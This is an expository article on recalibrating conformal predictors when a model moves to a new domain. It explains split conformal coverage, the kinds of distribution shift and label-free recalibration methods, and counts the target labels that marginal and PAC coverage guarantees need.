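# Recalibrating conformal predictors with small labeled samples from a new domain

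## What conformal prediction guarantees and how a new domain breaks it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for quantifying the uncertainty in a predictive model's output. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one, such as a short list of possible diagnoses for a scan or a range of values for the strength of a concrete mix. The user chooses a rate in advance, often 90%, and the method guarantees that the set contains the truth at least that often. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the idea to 1998 work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, and credit Papadopoulos and colleagues with the 2002 split version, which most people now use.

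The guarantee holds for any model, data distribution and sample size, as long as the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the cases the predictor is used on. A tumor classifier calibrated at one hospital and then installed at another no longer meets this condition. The first hospital is the source domain and the second is the target domain. The most direct repair is to calibrate again on labeled examples from the target domain. The main difficulty is that these labels require an expert's time, and often only a few dozen are available.

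### The split conformal procedure

The model is already trained and stays fixed. The user picks a nonconformity score s(x, y), which measures how badly a candidate answer y fits an input x according to the model. For a regression model f, the usual score is the absolute residual, |y − f(x)|. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability that the model assigns to label y.

The user also needs a calibration set of n labeled examples not used in training. The miss rate the user will tolerate is α, so α = 0.10 means 90% coverage. The procedure is as follows.

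1. Compute the score of each calibration example with its true answer. This gives n numbers, S₁, …, Sₙ.
2. Sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q.
4. For a new input x, return every candidate y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.10, k is 90, so the threshold q is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q under the residual score, and the labels with probability at least 1 − q under the classifier's score. Splitting is appealing largely because it avoids retraining the model for every candidate answer, as the older "full" version of the method does.

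### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a weaker requirement, though, because draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable but are not independent.

Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the test case with its true answer. The user never sees this score, but the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. For simplicity, suppose that no two scores tie.

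- The user fixed the score function before looking at the calibration examples, so every example passes through the same function. If the n calibration examples and the test case are exchangeable, their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.
- The test score is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 in the combined list.
- The test score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank in the combined list is at most k.

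Putting these together,

P(the set contains the truth) = P(rank of Sₙ₊₁ ≤ k) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties between scores can only increase coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the method is not overly conservative.

The proof also explains the n + 1 in the formula for k. With ten calibration examples and a 90% target, the formula gives k = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, and the tenth smallest score covers a new case with probability 10/11, about 91%. The smallest threshold that covers 90% of the calibration examples is the ninth smallest score, which covers a new case with probability 9/11, about 82%, and so misses the target. Using n + 1 instead of n hardly matters with a thousand examples.

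The argument uses exchangeability in the second step, to make all ranks equally likely, and the other steps only involve counting. The second step also requires keeping the calibration examples out of the training data. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so the calibration scores would otherwise be low, and the test score would tend to rank near the top.

Statisticians call this guarantee marginal coverage. The probability is an average over test cases and over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, so coverage with a particular calibration set can be above or below 90%, and with few labels it can easily be well below.

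### Validity is cheap, small sets are not

When the calibration sample is small enough, the rank k is larger than n. With eight calibration scores and α = 0.10, k = ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, and the predictor returns every possible answer. This set is valid because it always contains the correct answer, but it is useless because it doesn't rule out any others.

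Coverage alone is not enough to make a predictor useful. If two predictors have the same coverage, the one with smaller prediction sets gives the user more information. The coverage guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the model's scores on true answers are large and spread out, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. The choice of score also affects the sets. The plain residual score gives every case an interval of the same width. Dividing the residual by an estimate of the local noise makes intervals narrow where the problem is easy and wide where it is hard, with the same marginal coverage.

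Even average set size can omit important information when there are few possible answers. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2023) describes a two-class diagnosis with a 90% coverage target. One predictor could meet the target with 80% correct single answers, 10% wrong single answers and 10% sets that contain both classes. Another could meet it by returning both classes 90% of the time and a wrong single answer the other 10%. Both have exactly 90% coverage, but a clinician would not want the second, because its single answers are always wrong.

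### How the target domain can differ

The joint distribution of inputs X and answers Y can change in several ways, which researchers distinguish because they need different remedies.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the distribution of the answer given the input stays the same. For example, one group of patients may have low scores and another high scores. If the low-score group makes up more of the source than of the target, the source threshold will be too low for the target. The threshold can also be too high. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates a case where the noise in Y grows with X and the test inputs are concentrated where the noise is low. The intervals still met the 0.90 coverage target, with coverage of 0.946, but their half-width was 2.51 when 2.13 would have been enough.

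In label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. For example, a disease may be rare in one region and common in another but look the same on a scan in both. A single threshold usually covers some classes above the target rate and others below it, so a new mix of classes changes the average coverage.

The relation between inputs and answers can also change, so that the same input has a different correct answer. For example, an engine with a fault absent from the training data may produce familiar sensor readings but have much less life left. This kind of shift is the hardest to detect from inputs alone, because the inputs may not look unusual. Covariate and label shift each leave one part of the joint distribution unchanged, which makes some repairs possible without target labels. Those repairs generally don't work when the relation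 itself changes, and real domains tend to combine all of these shifts.

Mehrtens and colleagues trained tumor classifiers on tissue slides from three of the five clinics in the CAMELYON17 collection. The conformal sets reached the target coverage on held-out images from the training domain but fell below it on images from two other clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the target coverage.

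Coverage can fall far below the nominal level in a new domain. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at a nominal coverage of 95%. When the test data resembled the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. When the test cases lay outside the training range, such as concrete older than any training specimen or a new fault mode in turbofan engines, mean coverage fell to between 40% and 75% across the 11 methods that always return an interval. Those 11 include Bayesian and ensemble methods, so the problem is not specific to conformal prediction, although only conformal prediction had a finite-sample guarantee before the shift.

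### A running example with uniform scores

Any kind of shift affects coverage only through the distribution of the true answers' scores. Let F be the distribution function of those scores in the target domain, so that F(t) is the share of target cases whose true answer scores at most t. The coverage of any fixed threshold q in the target domain is then F(q). *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) sets this out for a threshold computed on source data.

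As a running example, suppose that source scores are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, target scores are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1.2, and α = 0.10. With plenty of source data, the threshold is close to 0.9. This threshold covers only 0.9/1.2 = 75% of target cases, raising the miss rate from 10% to 25%. Covering 90% of target cases requires a threshold of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

| Threshold | Coverage in the source | Coverage in the target |
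|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 75% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 1.08 | 100% | 90% |

Assuming a uniform source loses no generality. Conformal prediction depends only on the ranks of the scores, so, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, one can analyze untied scores as if they were uniform. The uniform target is a simplification, because real shifts are seldom as regular as this one. It stretches every score by a fifth, as would happen if a regression model's errors all grew by 20% in the new domain.

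In the middle row of the table, no source score exceeds 1, so even a threshold set at the largest source calibration score covers at most 83.3% of the target, however large the calibration set is. Asking for 99% coverage on the source instead of 90% therefore does not solve the problem. Collecting more source data does not solve it either, because that only brings the threshold closer to 0.9. Unless the user returns every answer, they need some information about the target.

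### What recalibration changes

Recalibration keeps the model and the score function fixed and recomputes only the threshold, using the procedure described above with labeled target examples as the calibration set. In the example, this means estimating 1.08 and using the estimate in place of 0.9. The rank proof applies unchanged because the calibration examples and the test cases are exchangeable again. The user does not have to work out which kind of shift took place, because recalibration handles a change in the relation between inputs and answers as easily as a change in the inputs. Many other remedies fail when that relation changes.

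Recalibration does not improve the model itself. If the model ranks wrong answers highly in the new domain, it will still do so after recalibration, and the prediction sets must include more labels to cover the true one. Siahkali and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after altering the images' appearance and adding noise. They aimed for 80% coverage. At a moderate level of distortion, the source threshold covered 51.5% of cases, with an average of 0.86 labels per set. (The average can be below one because some sets are empty.) A threshold from labeled target data covered 79.8%, with 2.34 labels per set. At the strongest distortion, the source threshold covered only 30%, while the target threshold restored 80% coverage with an average of 5.06 labels. Sets that contain half of the possible labels accurately reflect the classifier's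 uncertainty about those images, but they give little help to anyone who has to choose one label.

The same tradeoff appears with a much smaller sample in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer. With a 90% target, a classifier trained and calibrated on one patient cohort reached 84.7% coverage on another. The study then kept the classifier and recalibrated only the conformal layer, using 37 cases from the new cohort. Over 20 random splits, coverage averaged 97.3%, but the predictor abstained on 49.5% of cases. For 37 untied scores, the plain rank formula gives an expected coverage of 35/38, about 92%, so the small sample alone doesn't explain how cautious the sets were.

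## Deciding whether labels from the new domain are needed

Unlabeled target inputs are usually very easy to collect, so several methods try to set the target threshold using only those inputs and labeled source data. These methods can work only under an assumption that links the two domains, because the target inputs alone do not determine the threshold.

### Why unlabeled inputs do not determine the threshold

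*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for class-conditional coverage, which is coverage computed separately for each true class. Its Proposition 2 compares two target distributions with the same inputs but different labels.

Suppose a classifier separates tumor from normal tissue, and the target slides fall into two regions of input space. Region A holds 20% of the slides, perhaps those with an unfamiliar stain, and region B holds the other 80%. The nonconformity score of the answer "tumor" is uniformly distributed between 1.2 and 1.4 in region A and between 0 and 1 in region B. For simplicity, a quarter of the slides in region B show a tumor, whatever their score. The two targets differ only in region A.

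| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumors among slides in region A | none | all |
| Tumors among slides in region B | 25% | 25% |
| Tumors among all slides | 20% | 40% |
| Threshold that covers 90% of tumors | 0.90 | 1.36 |

Half of the tumors in target 2 lie in region A, where every score exceeds 0.90. The threshold that suits target 1 would therefore cover only 45% of the tumors in target 2.

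Without target labels, it is impossible to tell which of the two targets is the real one. Both have the same slides and classifier outputs, and the source data fit both equally well because no assumption yet relates the source labels to the target labels. More unlabeled slides would only make the estimates of the 20% and the 80% more precise.

A rule that uses no target labels must return the same sets on both targets, so covering target 2 forces it to include unnecessary labels in target 1. In target 2, tumors make up 40% of slides, and the rule is allowed to miss a tenth of them, or 4% of all slides. Region A contains 20% of all slides, so even if every miss falls there, the rule must still include "tumor" for 16% of all slides within that region. In target 1, no slide in region A shows a tumor, so those inclusions add an average of 0.16 unnecessary labels per slide. In general, the rule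 adds an average of at least m(θ − α)/θ unnecessary labels per input in target 1, where m is the share of inputs in region A and θ is the share of the class's cases that lie there in target 2. The bound applies to every label-free rule that covers both targets, including rules that choose their sets at random.

### What carries over to marginal coverage

The proposition doesn't apply directly to marginal coverage. If region A contained only 5% of the slides, a rule could miss every case there and still reach 90% coverage overall. But the underlying problem remains, as a simpler pair of targets shows.

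Suppose a two-class model gives its top answer a probability of 0.8 on every target input. The score is one minus the probability, so the top answer scores 0.2 and the other scores 0.8. If the top answer is always right in the target domain, a threshold of 0.2 is enough, and every set has one label. If the top answer is wrong on a random 30% of cases, that threshold covers only 70% of them, so it has to rise to 0.8, which puts both labels in every set.

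The unlabeled data are again identical for the two targets. Randomizing between the two thresholds helps only a little, because a rule must still return both labels two-thirds of the time to cover 90% of the harder target. It will return both just as often on the easier target, where the second label is never right.

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) gives a general bound for marginal coverage. If a label-free procedure must reach 1 − α coverage on every target distribution with the given inputs, its worst-case expected set size is at least (1 − α) times the number of labels. With ten classes and a 90% target, that is nine labels. For example, if the true labels are random and unrelated to the inputs, a set with nine of the ten labels contains the true label 90% of the time, and smaller sets fall short. Such a target would need large sets even with labeled data, but the label-free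 procedure must return equally large sets even when the classifier predicts the labels for the same inputs almost perfectly.

### Testing a label-free threshold

Both arguments allow inputs and answers in the target domain to be related in any way. A label-free method avoids them by making an assumption that rules out most of those relations. If the assumption is wrong, the threshold can be wrong too. A small labeled sample gives a rough test of the threshold.

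The test counts misses, which are true answers that score above the threshold. With 40 labels from the new domain and nominal coverage of 90%, four misses are expected, and eight or more occur only about 4% of the time. Eight or more occur about 82% of the time if coverage is really 75%, as in the running example, but only about 24% of the time if it is 85%. Forty labels can therefore reveal a large shortfall in coverage but will often miss a moderate one.

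### Covariate shift and density-ratio weighting

For covariate shift, where only the distribution of the inputs changes, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, reweight the source scores. Each source example gets a weight w(x), the density of its input in the target divided by its density in the source. If hard cases make up 20% of the source and 80% of the target, each hard case gets a weight of 4 and each easy case a weight of 0.25. The threshold is the smallest t for which

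Σ w(Xᵢ)·1{Sᵢ ≤ t} / (Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α,

where both sums run over the source calibration set and Xₙ₊₁ is the test input. With equal weights, this reduces to the ordinary conformal threshold. If the ratio is correct, marginal coverage in the target is at least 1 − α. The ratio must also exist, so every kind of input that occurs in the target has to occur in the source.

Weighting makes the source sample less informative, because a few heavily weighted examples can largely determine the threshold. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, measures the effect on calibration-conditional coverage, the coverage obtained with one particular calibration set. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and 1% of the target, so its members get a weight of about 21. Earlier bounds divided the calibration size by this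 largest weight, so 1,000 source labels counted as about 48. Pournaderi instead divides by the average weight in the fraction α of the target with the largest weights. For α = 0.05, that average is 5.2, so the same 1,000 labels count as about 190.

The number of source labels required can still be large. One of Pournaderi's bounds uses only the largest weight. If that weight is 4 and the user wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%, the bound requires about 1,100 source labels to certify anything smaller than the set of all answers.

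In practice the user has to estimate the ratio, usually by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Pournaderi shows that estimation error can lower coverage by up to half the average absolute error in the normalized ratio, on top of sampling error. Only the part of the error that correlates with the score affects coverage. The user can't measure that part from the source calibration data, because those data would look the same if the estimated ratio were the true one.

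A labeled target sample can reveal a large overall drop in coverage, whether the cause is a bad ratio or a change in the relation between inputs and answers. It is much less useful for checking coverage in small subgroups. A sample of forty would include, on average, fewer than one member of the subgroup in Pournaderi's example.

### Label shift and class proportions

For label shift, where only the class proportions change, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same weighting with a ratio of class proportions instead of a ratio of input densities. A class that is three times as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of 3.

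Unlabeled target inputs can be enough to estimate the class proportions in the target domain under reasonable assumptions, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of diseased cases and 10% of healthy ones in the source domain. Under label shift, those rates also hold in the target domain. If the classifier flags 31% of target cases, the disease rate p there satisfies 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.31, so p is 30%.

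Podkopaev and Ramdas also consider a separate source threshold for each class. This needs no estimate of the class proportions, because each class's scores have the same distribution in both domains. In a simulation of pure label shift with 60 classes and a 90% target, Han and colleagues found that separate source thresholds covered 90.0% of cases overall and 89.2% in the worst class. In the same simulation, density-ratio weighting, which assumes a different kind of shift, covered only 79.9% in the worst class.

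With a few labels, the user can check this link by comparing the estimated class proportions with the observed ones and by counting misses within each class. The second check is weak for rare classes, because a class with a 10% share contributes only about four of 40 labels.

### Predicting the threshold from the model's confidence

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, assume neither kind of shift. They observe that some stricter miss rate β, applied to the source data, would give the threshold needed for the target. They estimate β from the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer.

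1. Find the confidence level below which a share α of the target inputs fall.
2. Take the share of source inputs below that level as the estimate of β.
3. Make a second estimate from the high-confidence end of the two distributions, and keep the smaller one.
4. Compute the ordinary conformal threshold on the source data with β in place of α.

For example, suppose 10% of target inputs but only 4% of source inputs have confidence below 0.4. The first estimate of β is then 0.04. If the second estimate is at least 0.04, the user calibrates for 96% coverage on the source to get 90% coverage on the target.

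This works if a drop in coverage comes with a corresponding drop in confidence. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that this happens in a two-class model with one reliable feature and one spurious feature, where the spurious feature's correlation with the label differs between the domains. In that model, target coverage converges to 1 − α as the sample sizes grow, provided α is below the classifier's source error rate.

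The method was also tested on image classifiers. One conformal predictor, calibrated for 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs, covered only 64% of sketches of the same kinds of objects. Two others that produced smaller prediction sets covered only 38%. Recalibrating with unlabeled images closed much of the coverage gap across several such shifts, and nearly all of it in some.

The method fails when a model becomes less accurate without becoming less confident. In the two-class example above, confidence is 0.8 on every input of both targets, so the method chooses the same threshold for both. The method can also choose only thresholds that the source scores supply. In the running example, no finite source threshold exceeds 1, so the method cannot reach the required 1.08. Counting misses on a labeled sample would reveal either failure if the loss of coverage is large.

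### Pseudo-labels under a bounded shift

Another option is to treat the classifier's own predictions on target inputs as if they were labels, and calibrate on those. Siahkali and colleagues analyze these pseudo-labels under two assumptions: the class proportions stay the same, and the inputs within each class move by no more than a fixed distance. They prove that

target coverage ≥ 1 − α − (source loss) − (sensitivity × shift).

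The source loss penalizes errors and correct predictions with small margins on source data. The last term is the product of the maximum rate at which the classifier's margin changes with the input and the average distance the inputs move. The guarantee is therefore below the nominal level unless both terms are zero.

Plain pseudo-labels tend to undercover because the predicted label always has the lowest score, which makes the calibration scores and the threshold too low. With the score that Siahkali and colleagues use, any finite threshold gives sets of at most one label, so coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. On the moderately distorted CIFAR-10 images described earlier, pseudo-labels gave 49.5% coverage against an 80% target, slightly less than the unadjusted source threshold gave.

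The improved version replaces the pseudo-label with a random label wherever the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold. It uses source data to set how much uncertainty triggers the replacement. On the same images, coverage rose to 90.9% with 3.84 labels per set, compared with 2.34 when calibrating with true target labels. On heavily distorted images of handwritten digits, coverage was only 52.5%. The method can therefore land well above or well below the 80% target. Forty labels would easily reveal the low coverage on the digits, with about 19 misses instead of the expected eight.

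### Paired observations

When a new sensor replaces an old one, the two can often record the same scenes for a while. Doula's method uses these pairs of recordings, which need no labels. It learns a map from old inputs to new ones, applies the map to the labeled source examples, and calibrates the target model on the results. The main assumption is that both recordings in a pair have the same true label.

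Because the map is imperfect, Doula adds a correction. Let d be the largest amount by which the model's uncertainty appears lower on mapped inputs than on real target inputs, plus a margin for sampling error. Doula then calibrates at a miss rate of α − d, or at zero if d exceeds α. When d is at most α, coverage is at least 1 − α − ε with high probability over the unlabeled samples, where ε is the part of the mismatch in the true answers' scores that the model's uncertainty does not reflect.

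Doula tested this on severely blurred and noisy images from 100 classes, with a 90% target. Calibration on mapped examples alone covered 88%, with 41.1 labels per set. The correction raised coverage to 91% and set size to 47.7, compared with 89% and 42.1 for calibration on true target labels. A change from radar to optical satellite images was harder, with d at 0.32, well above α. The corrected sets averaged 2.51 labels, whereas sets calibrated on target labels would have averaged 1.02. The corrected sets covered about 99%, although the guarantee for that value of d is at most 68%.

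Estimating ε requires target labels. Doula used held-out labels to estimate that ε was at most 0.044 on the corrupted images. Forty labels are too few to reliably detect a drop that small, so the user has to rely mainly on the quality of the pairs.

### When to go without target labels

Han and colleagues recommend first stating the assumed relation between the domains, then collecting target labels if that relation does not determine the thresholds. The assumed relation should be based on knowledge of how the two datasets arose. Covariate shift is a reasonable assumption for a hospital with older patients but the same scanners and diagnostic criteria, at least if the source includes enough older patients. When a sensor is replaced, a period of simultaneous recording by the old and new sensors supports the use of paired measurements. Good results on someone else's benchmark do not establish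 the relation, because they depend on the shifts in that benchmark.

Unlabeled data can rule a method out. There is reason not to trust a label-free threshold if some target inputs have no source counterpart, a few weights dominate or d is large. Passing these checks does not confirm the link, since the two-class example could pass them all and still have 70% coverage.

A label-free method is therefore appropriate only when the user can state and defend a link between the domains. Otherwise, the user should label some cases from the new domain. For 90% coverage, the ordinary conformal formula needs only nine labels to give a finite threshold, and its marginal guarantee requires no link to the source domain.

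## Choosing a guarantee and counting the labels it needs

Nine labels are enough for a marginal guarantee of 90%, but the user draws only one calibration set and keeps its threshold. From then on, the user depends on the calibration-conditional coverage of that threshold. The distribution of this coverage across calibration sets has an exact formula, which gives the number of labels each kind of guarantee requires.

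### The distribution of coverage across calibration sets

Suppose the user draws n labeled cases independently from the target domain and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score (the k-th order statistic). As before, F is the distribution function of the true answers' scores in the target domain, so the coverage C is F evaluated at the threshold. Assume for now that F is continuous, which rules out ties.

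1. Replace each score Sᵢ with Uᵢ = F(Sᵢ), the share of target cases that score no higher. Whatever the shape of F, these n numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. This replacement keeps the scores in the same order, so C is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers.
3. The k-th smallest number is at most t exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most t. Each of them is at most t with probability t.

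Therefore

P(C ≤ t) = P(Bin(n, t) ≥ k),

where Bin(n, t) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability t. The right-hand side is the distribution function of Beta(k, n + 1 − k), a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density at t is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, because k − 1 of the numbers have to fall below t and n − k above it.

The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1), which matches the earlier result from ranks. When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the mean is exactly 1 − α and the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

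The spread of coverage depends only on n and k, not on F, so it is the same for an accurate model and a poor one. According to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022), Wilks published the underlying fact about order statistics in 1941, and statisticians spent the following decade building "tolerance regions" on it. *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (Vovk, 2012) brought the idea to split conformal prediction, then usually called "inductive". Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a general version that allows tied scores. With ties, the chance of falling below any given coverage is no larger than the Beta distribution gives, so the numbers below are safe for a classifier whose scores take only a few distinct values.

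The result requires independent draws, whereas marginal coverage required only exchangeability. As an extreme example, suppose an archive holds exactly 100 cases whose scores are the numbers 1 to 100 in random order, and the user calibrates on 99 of them to predict the last. The 100 cases are exchangeable, and marginal coverage is 90%. But the 99 scores determine the missing one, so conditional coverage is 0% one time in ten and 100% otherwise. The same would be true of an archive of 10,000 cases if the user calibrated on all but one.

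The result is also specific to the split method. For full conformal prediction, the older version, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score for which marginal coverage holds but, with probability close to α, the predictor misses essentially every future case.

### Coverage from 9, 19 and 99 labels

The ordinary conformal threshold is finite when its rank, ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, is at most n. This requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, so 90% coverage needs at least nine labels, 95% needs 19 and 99% needs 99.

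With nine labels and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score. Coverage falls below 80% only if all nine cases come from the 80% of the target domain with the lowest scores, which happens with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. In the running example, where target scores are uniform between 0 and 1.2, the nine-label threshold averages 1.08, the value that gives 90% coverage, but it is below 0.96 in about 13% of samples.

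The table repeats the calculation for larger samples, all with a 90% target. The last column shows the coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed.

| Labels | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Below 85% | Below 80% | Coverage exceeded 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | 9.0 points | 39% | 23% | 13% | 71.7% |
| 19 | 18th | 6.5 points | 42% | 20% | 8% | 77.4% |
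| 29 | 27th | 5.4 points | 43% | 17% | 5% | 79.8% |
| 99 | 90th | 3.0 points | 46% | 6% | 0.3% | 84.7% |

Extra labels make the shortfall below 90% coverage smaller, but they also raise the chance of falling short toward one half, because the distribution of coverage becomes more symmetric around its mean.

Stricter targets have the same weakness at their minimum sample sizes. With 19 labels and a 95% target, coverage is below 90% in 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, of samples. With 99 labels and a 99% target, it is below 98% about as often. A user who collects only enough labels for a finite threshold therefore has about a one-in-seven chance of a true miss rate more than double the intended one.

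### Labels needed to land close to the target

A user may want coverage that is neither far below 90% nor far above it, because coverage far above the target means needlessly large prediction sets. The next table gives the smallest sample for which coverage falls within a given distance of 90% at least 90% of the time. The choice is limited to sample sizes that make mean coverage exactly 90%, which are 9, 19, 29 and so on.

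| Distance from 90% | Range of coverage | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80% to 100% | 19 |
| 5 points | 85% to 95% | 99 |
| 1 point | 89% to 91% | about 2,430 |

Reducing the allowed distance ε from 5 percentage points to 1 takes about 25 times as many labels. The standard deviation of coverage is close to 0.3/√n when α = 0.10, and for large n the distribution is nearly normal, so coverage falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time. Setting 1.645 × 0.3/√n equal to ε gives n ≈ (0.49/ε)², so halving the distance takes four times as many labels. The first row departs from this pattern partly because coverage cannot exceed 100%, so only a shortfall can take it outside the range.

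These counts come from the exact distribution. Simpler bounds are often far too pessimistic for small samples. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues also give an upper bound of exp(−2nΔ²) on the probability of a shortfall of Δ or more. Keeping coverage above 85% with 90% probability requires 461 labels under that bound, but 69 under the exact calculation. With a few dozen labels, it is better to compute the binomial probabilities directly, which any statistical package can do. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* gives new proofs that split conformal methods come near the desired coverage with high probability, given the calibration data.

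### A guarantee for one calibration set

A hospital that will use a single threshold for years may not be satisfied with a good average over thresholds it never computed. It can ask instead for coverage of at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ:

P(C ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. δ is the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set, and α is the miss rate the hospital tolerates otherwise.

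The distribution of C gives the threshold directly. Coverage falls short of 1 − α when at least k of the n cases come from the share 1 − α of the target domain with the lowest scores. The user therefore picks the smallest rank k for which

P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

Counting from the top, as Hulsman does, is often easier. Let m be the number of calibration scores above the threshold, so k = n − m. The user takes the largest m for which P(Bin(n, α) ≤ m) ≤ δ. With 100 labels, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, this probability is 2.4% for m = 4 and 5.8% for m = 5, so m is 4 and the threshold is the 96th smallest score. If the scores have no ties, a lower rank would violate the guarantee.

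The most cautious finite threshold is the largest score (k = n), which meets the condition only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. For α = δ = 0.10, this requires at least 22 labels, since 0.9²¹ is 10.9% and 0.9²² is 9.8%. With fewer labels, only the set that contains every possible answer satisfies the guarantee. The table compares these minimums with those for marginal coverage.

| Coverage target | Marginal coverage | PAC with 90% confidence | PAC with 95% confidence |
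|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 230 | 299 |

Raising the confidence level takes fewer additional labels than raising the coverage target. Going from 90% to 95% confidence increases the minimum number of labels by about a third, because that minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Going from 90% to 95% coverage doubles the minimum, because it grows roughly as 1/α.

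These counts are for one threshold. A user who wants a separate threshold for each class needs that many labels in every class, and even more if the guarantee must hold for all classes at once.

### What the PAC threshold costs

The PAC rule reaches its confidence level by using an ordinary conformal threshold at a stricter nominal level, so coverage is usually well above the target. The following ranks are for 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

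| Labels | Ordinary rank | PAC rank | Expected coverage with the PAC rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27 | 29 | 96.7% |
| 50 | 46 | 49 | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91 | 96 | 95.0% |
| 200 | 181 | 188 | 93.5% |
| 500 | 451 | 462 | 92.2% |

The excess over 90% shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, as the spread of coverage does. It falls from 5.0 points with 100 labels to 2.2 points with 500.

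How much this enlarges the prediction sets depends on the tail of the score distribution. Suppose a regression model has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. An interval with 90% coverage extends 1.64 on either side of the prediction, and one with 96.7% coverage extends 2.13, so the 29-label PAC interval is roughly 29% wider. With 100 labels it is about 19% wider, and with 500 about 7%. If the model occasionally makes very large errors, the increase in width at 29 labels can be much greater.

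Another drawback of setting the threshold at the largest score is that it depends on a single case. If an expert has mislabeled that case, every future set may be too large. With 46 labels, the threshold can be the second-largest score instead, and one bad label then does much less harm.

A PAC guarantee also implies a marginal one. Coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ, so average coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or 85.5% for a 90% target and 95% confidence. Hulsman points out that this general bound is loose for split conformal prediction, whose expected coverage at a given rank is known exactly. With 29 labels, the expected coverage is 96.7%, as listed in the table.

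### Choosing between the two guarantees

The right guarantee depends on who bears the consequences of an unlucky calibration set. If a company recalibrates the same classifier at 200 hospitals, with 19 labels at each, coverage under the ordinary rule averages 90% across the hospitals, which may be all the company wants to know. But about 17 hospitals will have coverage below 80%, and a hospital can't tell from its own threshold whether it is among them.

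If every hospital instead collects 29 labels and uses the PAC rule with 95% confidence, about nine hospitals will have coverage below 90%, and on average fewer than one will be below 80%. Average coverage rises to 96.7%, but clinicians at every hospital get larger prediction sets. The ordinary rule's smaller sets may well make it the better choice when the predictor narrows a list of diagnoses for a doctor who will examine the patient anyway. The PAC rule makes more sense when a single site relies on the 90% figure, for instance to decide which scans a specialist can skip.

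A site with few labels also has an intermediate option, which is to offer a weaker guarantee. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) develops this option for surrogate models, which are fast approximations to slow engineering simulations. A surrogate may predict air pressure over an aircraft's surface, with errors that differ between regions. Engineers then want a separate threshold for each region, and a region may contain few simulations even when the whole dataset is large.

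Their method takes a minimum acceptable coverage and a confidence level from the user and searches for the rank that achieves both. This is the PAC rule with the minimum coverage written in place of 1 − α. In their example with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, about 46% of ordinary conformal predictors have coverage below 90%, and about 10% have coverage below 86%. The PAC rule shifts the whole distribution of coverage upward until at most 5% of it lies below the chosen minimum. As the calibration set grows, the ordinary and PAC rules converge on the same quantile.

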